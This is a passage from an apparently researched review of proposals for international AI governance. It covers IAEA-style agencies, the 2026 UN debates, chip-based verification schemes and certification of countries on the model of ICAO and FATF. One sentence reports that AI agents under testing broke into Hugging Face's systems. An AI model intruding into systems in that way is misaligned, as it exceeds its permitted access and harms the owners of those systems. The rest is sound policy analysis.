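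The evidence that earlier research influenced OpenAI's proposal is weaker. Turchin and colleagues cite a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI co-written by Miles Brundage and Helen Toner, whom OpenAI's post thanks. The citation shows that Turchin's group read Brundage and Toner, but not that those two read Turchin's group or that anyone at OpenAI had heard of Chesterman.

The Elders named the NPT and the IAEA as their models. Guterres mentioned the IAEA three weeks after OpenAI's post, when the comparison was already in the news. The IAEA as a common model is enough to explain the proposals from OpenAI, The Elders and Guterres. Names don't help to trace influence either, because Chesterman and Guest both arrived at the initials IAIA, and so did a group of security scholars who were proposing an agreement on incidents with autonomous weapons.

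### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism is about the comparison with nuclear technology. Stewart, whose argument Maas and Villalobos summarise, holds that nobody can safeguard AI systems in the way the IAEA safeguards nuclear material. Enriched uranium is scarce and physical, so inspectors can weigh it, seal it and notice if some goes missing. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy without any loss from the original, so checking the inventory would not reveal the copy. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy had already warned in 2018 that AGI would be much easier to reproduce than earlier disruptive technologies.

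Defenders of inspection can reply that training a frontier model takes a great deal of equipment, even if copying one takes almost none. Inspectors could monitor chips and data centres, and OpenAI's threshold would exempt the many smaller projects. This is a good answer for models that do not yet exist, but it does not cover a model that someone has stolen or that a company has released for anyone to download. Stewart suggested copying a different part of the IAEA's work, its advisory missions on physical protection, in which outside experts assess how well prepared a country's regulators are. Such missions would not have to count anything, but they would be a poor defence against a government determined to cheat.

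Drexel and Depp argued that even if inspections worked technically, such intense oversight would be prohibitively difficult to negotiate. In June 2023, R Street, an American think tank, called a global regulator both unwise and unlikely to work. It argued that many nations would never give up developing AI while their adversaries advanced. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) paper on regime complexes points to the internet as a precedent. The United States, the EU and China hold very different ideas of the state's role in the internet, and their disagreement has made even ITU leadership elections increasingly contentious.

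Defenders of inspection usually reply to R Street that governments refuse to hold back because they cannot tell whether their rivals are holding back, and that inspectors could tell them. Nuclear inspections did help states that distrusted each other to accept limits. But governments must agree to admit inspectors before they have any assurance about their rivals. The nuclear bargain also offered states technology in return for restraint. Maas and Villalobos observe that the strength of such an agency depends on supporting treaties and specific incentives to take part. Most of the 2023 designs contain neither, so Drexel and Depp have the stronger argument on this point.

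Kaushik and Korda thought the nuclear analogy was fundamentally wrong. They opposed what they saw as a wish for a "wholesale ban" on dangerous AI, and compared indiscriminate regulation of AI to regulating "the concept of nuclear fission itself". The nuclear regime controls particular materials and facilities, not the underlying physics, so a regime for AI in general would have nothing equivalent to control. The objection is sound against a broad ban like the one Turchin and colleagues considered. It mostly doesn't apply to the proposals from Chesterman, who drew a few red lines, and OpenAI, which exempted everything below a threshold. Maas and Villalobos leave open whether critics have been fair to concentrate on the analogy.

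Howard, by contrast, objects to what would happen if an agency succeeded. On this view, central control over access to frontier AI would favour laboratories that are already powerful and criminals willing to steal their models, with illiberal results. The concern about powerful laboratories is hard to dismiss because OpenAI wrote the best-known proposal. The exemption below the threshold protects small developers only until they become serious competitors.

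There is also the matter of time. Sepasspour and Law both point out that the IAEA did not begin with the powers for which people now admire it:

- **1957:** States found the agency.
- **1961:** The agency adopts its first safeguards document, INFCIRC/26.
- **1968:** States adopt the NPT, and the agency takes a leading role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.
- **1997:** The Additional Protocol strengthens its powers of verification.

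The NPT obliged its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The Additional Protocol came after inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret weapons programme. An AI agency founded in 2023 and developing at the same speed as the IAEA would adopt its first safeguards document in 2027 and receive its strongest powers in 2063.

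Lack of expertise was only part of the reason the inspection rules of 1997 took forty years to develop. Governments handed over more power when they had a new reason to, such as the prospect of many more nuclear states or the shock of Iraq. An AI agency could start with the 1997 rules and skip the decades of experiment, but its supporters are still relying on a comparable reason appearing early enough to be useful.

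### The United Nations debate of 2026

By the autumn of 2026 governments had more reason for concern. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems over the summer, and AI dominated the opening of the General Assembly in September. Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, lists the main events in *Statement*. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" in his last address to the Assembly, while Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

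On 23 September, France convened the UN Security Council to hear from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, an Associated Press report (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI warning that people could "lose control of the future to AI". Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked countries to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for loss of control. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age.

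The executives still requested less than Altman had proposed in 2023. Borenstein and Peltz report no renewed call for an agency with inspectors. Common tests and ways of verifying capabilities fall under the standard-setting and inspection functions of an "IAEA for AI", but national bodies could carry them out without anyone needing the authority to stop a project.

The United States objected even to this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". China's objection was different. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Ambassador Fu Cong defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology, warned against exclusive cliques and urged countries to promote open-source models. That position is compatible in principle with a UN body, but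 it would complicate inspection because anyone can copy an open model. The two governments had discussed a much smaller step, a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security.

Others that month used the nuclear comparison more freely. Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated for Secretary-General, told the news agency AFP that the world should regulate AI like nuclear weapons. In the interview, which Lrytas carried as *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she wanted the United States and China to reach an understanding but did not propose an agency. She also wanted to raise awareness of the need for regulation, and thought this would not be hard because everyone now knew that AI was a problem.

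Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argued that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson led The Elders when they asked for a treaty in 2023. Üzümcü used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites. Since private companies build most frontier AI, that organisation may be a better precedent than the IAEA, although far fewer people have proposed it as a model.

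Some campaigners had gone further than inspection and called for prohibition. Aguirre demanded a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves. He wanted every country to impose the halt through its own licensing and liability laws. Countries could then act without waiting for a treaty, but no one would check that the others had done the same.

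Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, answered the calls for a comprehensive ban in October. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he said that an equivalent of the IAEA was unlikely and that verification was practically impossible. He argued that the most advanced work may be secret, and that AI has a vast number of users, often serves both civilian and military purposes, and can be part of almost any system. The number of users is a problem for a ban on using AI, but it matters much less for an agency that would inspect only the few developers able to train a frontier model. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, especially inside military programmes, and the 2023 designs offered little to address it beyond the hope that large data centres are hard to hide.

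Guterres kept pressing for international oversight of AI until the end of his term. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, he asked governments to create a multilateral framework for managing AI risks by the following year, with independent and credible oversight (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)). He said they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). A day later he told the Security Council that AI companies must also be accountable, just as governments had held the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

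"Independent oversight" could mean either an inspectorate or a committee that reads national reports. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and his successor will inherit the negotiation. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, has promised to put the control of AI at the centre of its discussions and to seek a single set of global safety standards. American companies are working under a mainly self-regulatory agreement that their executives signed with Trump in September.

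## Verifying agreements by tracking computing power

Inspectors need something to measure, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. Before 2023, people who proposed inspecting AI seldom named an equivalent, although Turchin and colleagues did list supercomputers and chip factories among the things governments might restrict.

One likely reason for the vagueness is that nobody knew what a dangerous project would look like from outside. If it depended mainly on a clever algorithm, a small team might be able to run it on ordinary computers, and inspectors would have little to look for. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) noted in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that experts still disagreed about how much progress in AI depended on large amounts of computing power.

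### Why chips are easier to check than software

The same report, which had 59 authors, contains an early argument for measuring compute. A chip can perform only a finite, known number of operations per second, and making one requires physical materials that inspectors can count and track, whereas ideas, data, code and trained models cost almost nothing to copy. Brundage and colleagues concluded that hardware is "uniquely governable, at least in principle". But they put this in an appendix on arms control, much of it about autonomous weapons, and admitted that they did not know what hardware-based checks would look like. Their main recommendations were more modest. They called for better security features in AI chips and a trial in which a laboratory would account in detail for the computing power used in a single project.

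In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) discussed the idea in only part of one sentence. They mentioned large-scale compute as one of several things a central AI body could govern, and said they took no position on the specifics.

Computing power is also easier to track because few companies make the necessary chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the chip industry with the trade in sensitive nuclear goods. Each of these goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in AI chip production have only one to three.

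### Shavit's scheme

Knowing where the chips are is not enough, because a company can use the same chips to train a harmless model or a dangerous one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, March 2023) set out a three-part scheme for finding out what the chips had been doing. (Chinchilla is a language model.) A government could use the scheme to oversee its own companies, or countries could use it to check on each other.

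The first is a record on the chip. Training a neural network adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, and in a large training run each chip holds some of them in memory. At random moments, software built into the chip would pause its work, copy those weights to the owner's storage and record a hash. A hash is a short code that anyone with the copy can compute, but the copy can't be recovered from it, so an inspector who reads the hash learns nothing about the model. The owner can't later present a different set of weights, because they would produce a different hash.

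Next, inspectors would check the owner's account of the training run. Owners would keep a transcript of each run, with the data in order, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model. Because the weights at any point are the nearly unique result of the data and settings used until then, inspectors could test the transcript by repeating the training from one saved version to the next and comparing the results. They would choose only a few stretches to repeat, since repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original. This adapts "proof of learning", a technique that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help developers prove that they own a model.

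Both sides would run these checks on a small group of computers that they both trusted, with no outside connection. Inspectors would learn whether the run had followed the rules, but they would not see the data or the model. The rules could limit the total compute, certain kinds of training data or the model's scores on agreed tests.

The third part is supervision of the chip supply, since the other two are useless if a country has chips the inspectors do not know about. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. A group of governments would count the chips leaving these factories, follow each one to its buyer and keep a directory of owners. Inspectors would pick chips from the directory at random, check their serial numbers, read their records and look for signs of tampering. A company that did not want inspectors in its data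 centre could send the chosen chips to a neutral site.

Shavit presented this as a high-level design with a list of unsolved problems. The most important was that nobody had a provably secure way to check a training transcript. Some components did have precedents, such as the built-in software that the chipmaker Nvidia had already used to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

### How many inspectors the scheme would need

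Inspectors could examine only a sample of chips, because finding one record of a forbidden run would be enough to expose it. If *q* is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds such a record, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen chips holds one is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of finding a record, inspectors need a sample large enough to bring (1 − *q*)ⁿ down to 0.1.

Shavit estimated the staff needed to detect a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. The calculation goes as follows:

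1. A chip that performs 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second manages about 2.6 × 10²⁰ a day. The run therefore takes about 38,000 chip-days, or roughly 1,270 chips working for 30 days.
2. If the world has 10 million such chips, about one in 7,900 took part.
3. Each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, so about 95% of the chips involved will have done so at least once in 30 days. That makes *q* about one in 8,300.
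4. Inspectors must then examine about 19,000 chips every 30 days, or 232,000 a year.
5. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the job takes 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

The comparison with the IAEA is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the assumed number of chips an inspector can check in a year, and there was no experience on which to base that number. If an inspector could check only 200 chips a year, the agency would need more than 1,100 inspectors.

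The size of the run matters even more. The next table gives Shavit's figures for a world with 10 million Nvidia H100s, which are about a third as fast as the chip in the example.

| Operations in the run | Model of that size | Chips to inspect each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | PaLM | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | Projected | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Projected | 6,020 |
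| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | Projected | 58 |

The inspection workload depends on the share of the world's computing power that a training run uses. Checking the very largest projects would take little work, while searching for a run the size of GPT-3's, a model from 2020, would take thousands of inspectors. The scheme is therefore suited almost only to frontier AI.

### What Baker took from nuclear arms control

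In a companion paper, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined whether states would ever accept such checks. The review covered three kinds of agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system of each kind had no known major failure. But these systems had faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and there may have been violations that the public does not know about.

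Weaker systems failed in Iraq and elsewhere. Where IAEA inspectors worked without the Additional Protocol, they concentrated on declared sites and also missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria. Experts have suggested that negotiators left this gap because they expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret sites, thought most states could not build a complete fuel cycle alone, and considered wide-ranging access politically unacceptable.

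Baker argued that two preparations would make the main foreseeable difficulties of an AI treaty no worse than those that nuclear negotiators had managed. Researchers would have to develop secure, affordable ways of checking chips without exposing their owners' secrets. Governments would have to set up an early, incomplete verification system whose powers they could extend quickly when the political will appeared. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones.

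The paper's cost estimate is rougher. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and the world had somewhere between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, fewer of which had the newest AI chips. Baker concluded that inspecting chips would cost less than nuclear inspections or a "roughly similar" amount, which could mean anything less than ten times as much.

### The route into the 2023 proposals

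The evidence that this research reached OpenAI is better than the evidence for the earlier inspection agencies. Brundage, Leung and Toner, whom OpenAI thanked in its post of May 2023, all worked on the 2020 report, and Shavit thanks all three for feedback. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, with guidance from Leung. The idea of measuring projects by their compute was therefore available inside the company weeks before the post proposed its threshold. The idea may still have come from elsewhere, since AI companies had their own reasons to track compute.

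Ho's ten co-authors included four people who had also worked on the 2020 report (Brundage, Yoshua Bengio, Allan Dafoe and Gillian Hadfield). Ho and colleagues cite Shavit for the point that oversight of data centres may reveal large training runs, and suggest that automated monitoring could allow closer inspection without exposing secrets. They do not cite Baker's paper, but they reach a similar view of the politics from other studies of arms control. They write that negotiating verification is "always fraught" and often fails, as it did for the Biological Weapons Convention.

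The verification researchers had also read some of the institutional proposals, and both Shavit and Baker cite Erdélyi and Goldsmith's plan for an international AI organisation. The two groups were working on different parts of the same problem, and their work began to connect in 2023.

### What compute tracking cannot do

Falling costs are a problem for any rule based on compute. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the compute needed for a given level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. To keep track of everyone who could reach a fixed level, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller training runs. If the number of chips in the world stayed the same, the 232 inspectors in the example would have to increase to roughly 2,300 after two years and 23,000 after four. Shavit answers that society most needs time to adapt to new capabilities, which are likely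 to appear first in the largest runs. This is reasonable, but it means that verification would only delay the spread of a dangerous capability.

The record on protecting secrets during inspections is more encouraging. During inspections under the New START treaty, Russian and American officials put soft covers over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. According to Baker, states also let IAEA inspectors work close to sensitive centrifuges. AI may be a harder case because a thief can use a copied model immediately, whereas building a missile from a stolen design still takes years of engineering. Security at the AI companies was also poor when Belfield wrote in 2024. None met the level that the research institute RAND considers likely to stop criminal syndicates, let alone a hostile state.

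Hidden facilities would remain a worry even with a good directory of chips. Companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips before anyone proposed to track them, and governments may not be able to locate them all. Nuclear experience suggests that inspectors can tolerate a lot of uncertainty. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under its strongest safeguards had undeclared material or activities. But the largest AI projects are becoming easier to detect. Belfield expects that a frontier run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people.

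All of this depends on governments letting inspectors in. Ho and colleagues thought that adequate monitoring between rival powers would be very difficult to arrange, and that some states would stay out of an agreement because they feared others would secretly cheat. Shavit cites evidence from arms control that the strictest possible checks may make states less likely to comply, and so favours cheaper methods where they are good enough.

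### The technology since 2023

The most detailed later survey, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), proposes six largely independent layers of checks instead of relying on a single mechanism, so that a failure in one would not ruin the whole system. It also extends verification beyond training to the large-scale use of finished models.

| Layer | How it works | State in July 2025 |
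|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but serious security problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the data passing between chips with the declared use | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors | Instruments such as power meters show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Could fit existing chips, but the methods of analysis are unfinished |
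| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready to use, with uncertain effect |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Fairly simple and with precedents, but uncertain effect |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect their own evidence | In use elsewhere, but hard for third parties to check |

Taps and sensors would partly solve the problem of older chips, because owners could add them to equipment they already have, but they are still mostly designs. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every difficulty they identified, but warned that determined states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. The methods governments could use soonest depend on people, and nobody knows how well those methods would work against a state determined to keep a secret.

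Checking a chip's location is a simpler task. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that would exchange signals with a trusted landmark and use the delay to estimate the distance between them. Usually this would show only which country the chip was in, which is too imprecise to lead an inspector to a building but could help enforce export limits.

Better hardware would not settle what the rules should be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on compute as a stand-in because AI safety is too poorly understood to base the discussion on proof that a system is safe. The position had changed little by the following summer, when *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) pointed out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can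 confirm independently, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. Inspectors might therefore establish how much compute went into a model and still disagree about whether it was dangerous.

### Chips as a reason to join

Belfield's plan is to have chips inspected and also to use access to them as an incentive. Under a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Belfield would introduce the agreement in steps, starting with a unique identifier for every chip and a registry, then adding random audits and later on-chip security features. Ho and colleagues, whom Belfield cites, had suggested in 2023 that access to computing resources could be a reward for taking part. Belfield developed that suggestion into a proposed treaty modelled on the NPT.

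The plan provides the incentive that most inspection proposals lacked. It can also build on existing policy, because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict exports of chips or chipmaking equipment to China. But it has the least influence over the countries that matter most, because a state that can make its own advanced chips loses little from an import ban. The exporters would also have to accept the same certification if they wanted others to see the agreement as fair. The United States, whose export controls Belfield wants to build on, has already rejected new global structures to constrain AI.

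## International standards and the certification of countries

Belfield proposed that only certified countries be allowed to import AI chips, which would require a body to certify them. The International AI Organization (IAIO) proposed in 2023 would do this, whereas the IAIO proposed in 2018 was to be a forum for discussion.

### The forum of 2018

Before the 2023 proposals, Chidambaram (2017) argued in *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* for a single global regulator to cover every application of AI.

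Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith looked more closely at what kind of body would be feasible in the first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a conference paper from 2018. They took six trade-offs from research on international law and applied each to AI:

- binding commitments or flexible cooperation
- delegated authority or national autonomy
- shared information or closely held information
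- low costs in the long run or a cheap first agreement
- a large administration or a minimal one
- routine business or crisis and uncertainty

Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought AI would probably need a strong organisation in the long run, because violations would be hard to detect, states would be tempted to cheat, and one country's policies would affect others. But in 2018 nobody could say what problems AI would raise, and states would not give up authority over a technology with military uses. Erdélyi and Goldsmith therefore recommended starting with an informal forum and soft law, meaning non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards. The aim was to bring governments together before they passed incompatible laws, which are politically awkward to undo. The forum might later acquire real powers, as the GATT trade agreement did when it grew into the World Trade Organization (WTO), or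 it might work well without them.

The 2020 revision of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* added a neutral host country to the proposal, to limit political conflict. It also favoured a new organisation less strongly than the earlier version had. It argued that the OECD, UNESCO, the Global Partnership on AI or a roundtable that met in Dubai could take the role, and that if one of them did, another body would be counterproductive.

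### Certification step by step

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, did not want to wait for states to give an international body real powers. Their organisation would pass judgement on countries, and national trade laws would supply the penalties. The scheme has four steps:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards together with national regulators and companies, at first for threats to public safety from frontier AI.
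2. Each country puts the standards into its own law and regulates its own firms.
3. The organisation audits the country. It checks the laws and the authorities' ability to enforce them, then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Certified countries bar imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified places. They can also withhold advanced chips and other inputs from those places.

Trager and colleagues sketch what the standards might require. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations, a level between GPT-3 and PaLM in Shavit's figures. Before training began, the developer would have to tell the regulator about the data, hardware and method, and either the developer or an outside assessor would evaluate the risks. Companies that train models on this scale would need a separate licence, which would depend on their security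 and record. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence. These data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies, and would have to report customers who trained frontier models.

National regulators would do nearly all the inspections, so foreign officials would not need to enter an American or Chinese laboratory. This is the main difference from an agency modelled on the IAEA. The organisation would inspect firms itself only when a government asked it to, probably because the country was too small or too poor to maintain its own regulator. That government would still have to impose any penalties.

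*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) distinguishes a basic form of enforcement from a strong one. In the basic form, each participating country decides for itself whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. But restricting trade is costly, and every government would prefer that the others do it.

Under the strong form, a country is certified only if it writes the restrictions into its own law, after some time to prepare. Enforcement then becomes the default, because a government that wanted to keep trading with an uncertified partner would have to make the political effort to change the law and put its own certificate at risk. Trager and colleagues point out that some shipping rules already work like this. They also admit that the strong form would be harder to launch, and that if one important market left, others could follow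 until only the basic form remained, if the agreement survived at all.

### Why the scheme leaves out military AI

The scheme excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues give three reasons. First, private companies lead the field. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, while the US government invested about $3 billion. Second, regulating civilian AI looked feasible because the leading countries were already discussing it. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, and they did not want civilian rules to wait for it. They hoped that experience with civilian monitoring would later help with military agreements.

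Limiting the scheme to civilian AI is a sensible way to start, but it is hard to separate civilian from military use for general-purpose models. An army can buy a model that a company trained for everyone. A government could also remove a risky project from the scheme by taking it over.

### The models from aviation, shipping and finance

The 2023 scheme combines features of ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. All three assess countries and leave it to others to act on the results.

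| Organisation | What it audits | Who acts on a bad result | What it costs the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Oversight of airlines, airports and aircraft | Other countries' aviation authorities | Its airlines can lose routes |
| IMO | Application of shipping rules | Other countries' ports | Its ships face delay, detention or refusal |
| FATF | Measures against money laundering and terrorist financing | Governments and banks | Its dealings with foreign banks become harder |
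| IAIO (2023) | Regulation of frontier AI | Other countries' trade authorities | Its firms lose markets and perhaps chips |

ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, and the country then had to resolve a significant safety concern. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its staff, and France, Britain and Singapore provided courses. The threat behind such audits is that the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines if it finds the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. Countries can also act without an audit. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh after a Russia-bound charter flight from the Egyptian resort crashed in the Sinai.

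The European Union spent years checking the Philippines' training of ships' officers against an IMO convention. It came close to withdrawing recognition of Filipino certificates, which would have put many officers on European ships out of work. In March 2023, after the Philippines made improvements, the EU decided to keep recognising the certificates. In 2018, FATF put Pakistan on its "grey list" of countries with weak controls. It removed Pakistan in 2022, after the government tightened its laws and enforcement.

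Trager and colleagues also report that the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Neither figure proves much, because aircraft would have become safer anyway and, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to tell whether money laundering has declined. They cite better evidence from a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects and that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to succeed.

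### What would happen to an uncertified country

Suppose a country called Norland has one good AI company and no AI regulator. The company trains a large model and sells access to it online. A Norland manufacturer uses the model in the software of its hospital scanners, most of which it exports.

The organisation audits Norland, finds that nobody there licenses large training runs, and refuses to certify the country. Certified countries block the AI company's online service. They also turn away the scanners, whose software depends on an uncertified model. When the AI company tries to buy new chips, the exporting countries refuse to sell them. The scanner manufacturer can save its exports by switching to a model from a certified country, so the AI company starts to lose customers at home too.

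Companies are now lobbying Norland's government for stricter regulation. The government could set up a regulator with help from the organisation, as the Kyrgyz Republic got help from ICAO. Letting the organisation inspect the AI company, with the government promising to punish any violations, would be cheaper and probably quicker. Either way, Norland passes its next audit and trade resumes.

The basic form of enforcement requires nothing further. Under the strong form, Norland must also stop importing AI products from an uncertified neighbour, even if the two countries trade heavily. The neighbour then loses another market and has another reason to apply for a certificate.

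### Looser designs from 2023

A month before the certification scheme appeared, Ho and colleagues described an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would aim to spread and harmonise regulation by setting standards and helping countries apply them. It would also aim to monitor compliance, which might be necessary if states had reasons to undercut one another's rules.

The certification scheme works out in detail one monitoring method that Ho and colleagues considered, ICAO-style audits of countries. They also suggested that states might restrict imports of AI from uncertified countries, which is the scheme's main penalty. They left open how much weight their organisation should give to each objective.

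The agency that Marcus and Reuel proposed in April was looser still, but some critics thought even this went too far. Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* warned of an invasive government that could monitor how people use AI and punish unapproved uses. That warning does not fit a body meant to bring experts together. It would apply better to certification if the standards ever covered what AI systems may say, because countries could then use access to their markets to export their speech rules. Trager and colleagues begin with public safety partly because countries agree more about it, but they acknowledge that the scheme could expand to other harms.

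### Whether the later IAIO descends from the earlier one

Neither Trager and colleagues nor Ho and colleagues cite Erdélyi and Goldsmith, and the examples Ho and colleagues give of earlier proposals for a governance organisation all date from 2023. Erdélyi and Goldsmith modelled their design on the GATT and on informal groups such as the Basel Committee, in which banking supervisors cooperate, while Trager and colleagues looked to organisations that audit countries.

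Erdélyi and Goldsmith's 2018 plan for an IAIO has some indirect connections to the 2023 proposals. Trager and colleagues cite Shavit's and Baker's papers on verification, both of which cite the plan. José Jaime Villalobos, who co-wrote the certification scheme with eleven others, described the plan in a review with Maas the same year, so he, at least, knew of it by the end of 2023. Erdélyi and Goldsmith relied heavily on the political scientist Duncan Snidal's work on soft law and informal organisations, and Snidal later co-wrote the paper by Ho and colleagues. None of this suggests that the plan shaped the certification scheme.

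The links among the 2023 papers are much stronger. The certification proposal shares three authors with the paper by Ho and colleagues, which it cites, and one, Reuel, with the April article, which it does not cite. A missing citation therefore does not prove that two papers are unconnected.

### Whether trade law would allow it

WTO rules generally forbid countries from discriminating between trading partners, but they make exceptions for measures that protect life, health or essential security. Trager and colleagues note that lawyers disagree about whether these rules cover AI, but they think import bans might have to pass a "necessity test". A WTO panel would consider how important the protected interest is, how much the ban helps protect it, how severely the ban restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available.

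They think a well-designed ban would probably pass. The last part of the test looks the most difficult. Norland could argue that importing countries should test its company's model instead of banning it because of the regulator's failings. The importers could reply that testing the finished product would miss a lot, such as how well the company protects the model from theft.

An older dispute suggests how the WTO might treat trade restrictions based on certification. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the purpose of the ban but ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly, in part by requiring other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own. It upheld the ban in 2001, after the United States had agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness.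 An AI scheme with international standards and some freedom in how countries meet them would be in a better position than the American ban was in 1998. A country that lost a dispute might have little recourse, since the Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear appeals since December 2019.

### Whether customs officers could find the AI

Aviation authorities know which country an airline comes from, and port officials know which flag a ship flies, but nothing about a hospital scanner shows where the AI model inside it was trained. Trager and colleagues also want import standards to cover any AI used in developing a product, which is even harder to check. If an engineer asked an uncertified chatbot to improve a circuit, the finished device might break the rules, and no inspection of the device would reveal it.

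The timber trade offers a partial solution. The Forest Stewardship Council certifies each company that handles its wood, so buyers can trace the wood back to the forest. Developers can mark digital files in a similar way, but honest companies would do most of the marking. Online services also cross borders without passing through customs. Trager and colleagues concede that the scheme would need better controls on software to work. A narrower rule, covering only access to models and products that openly contain them, would be much easier to enforce. Restrictions on chips would avoid most of the problem.

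### Whether the standards could keep up

Ho and colleagues warn that international standard-setting is usually slow, and that models at the frontier one year are outdated and widely available the next. A fixed threshold of 10²⁴ operations would soon apply to ordinary models as well as the most advanced ones, and as algorithms improved, dangerous models could fall below it.

To adjust the threshold, the organisation would need to know how efficient the best algorithms are, but the companies that know have good reason to keep this secret. The organisation could accept a government's recommended standard without being told the technical reasons for it. The IAEA does something somewhat similar when it uses national intelligence without requiring governments to reveal their sources. But other countries might suspect that the standard was meant to protect the recommending country's companies.

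Trager and colleagues thought a private organisation or a public-private partnership might move faster than a UN agency. ICANN, the private body that manages the internet's domain names, is effective, though governments often complain that it lacks legitimate oversight. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, however, described technical standards as one of the areas where the UN's experience gave it an advantage.

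Trager and colleagues proposed an ambitious timetable, in which a summit would start the process and governments would agree on the organisation's structure within six months. There was a precedent for such speed, as 52 governments had negotiated ICAO's founding convention in little more than a month in 1944. Governments held a summit at Bletchley less than three months after the proposal came out, but they did not begin negotiations on such an organisation.

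### Why the largest AI powers would join

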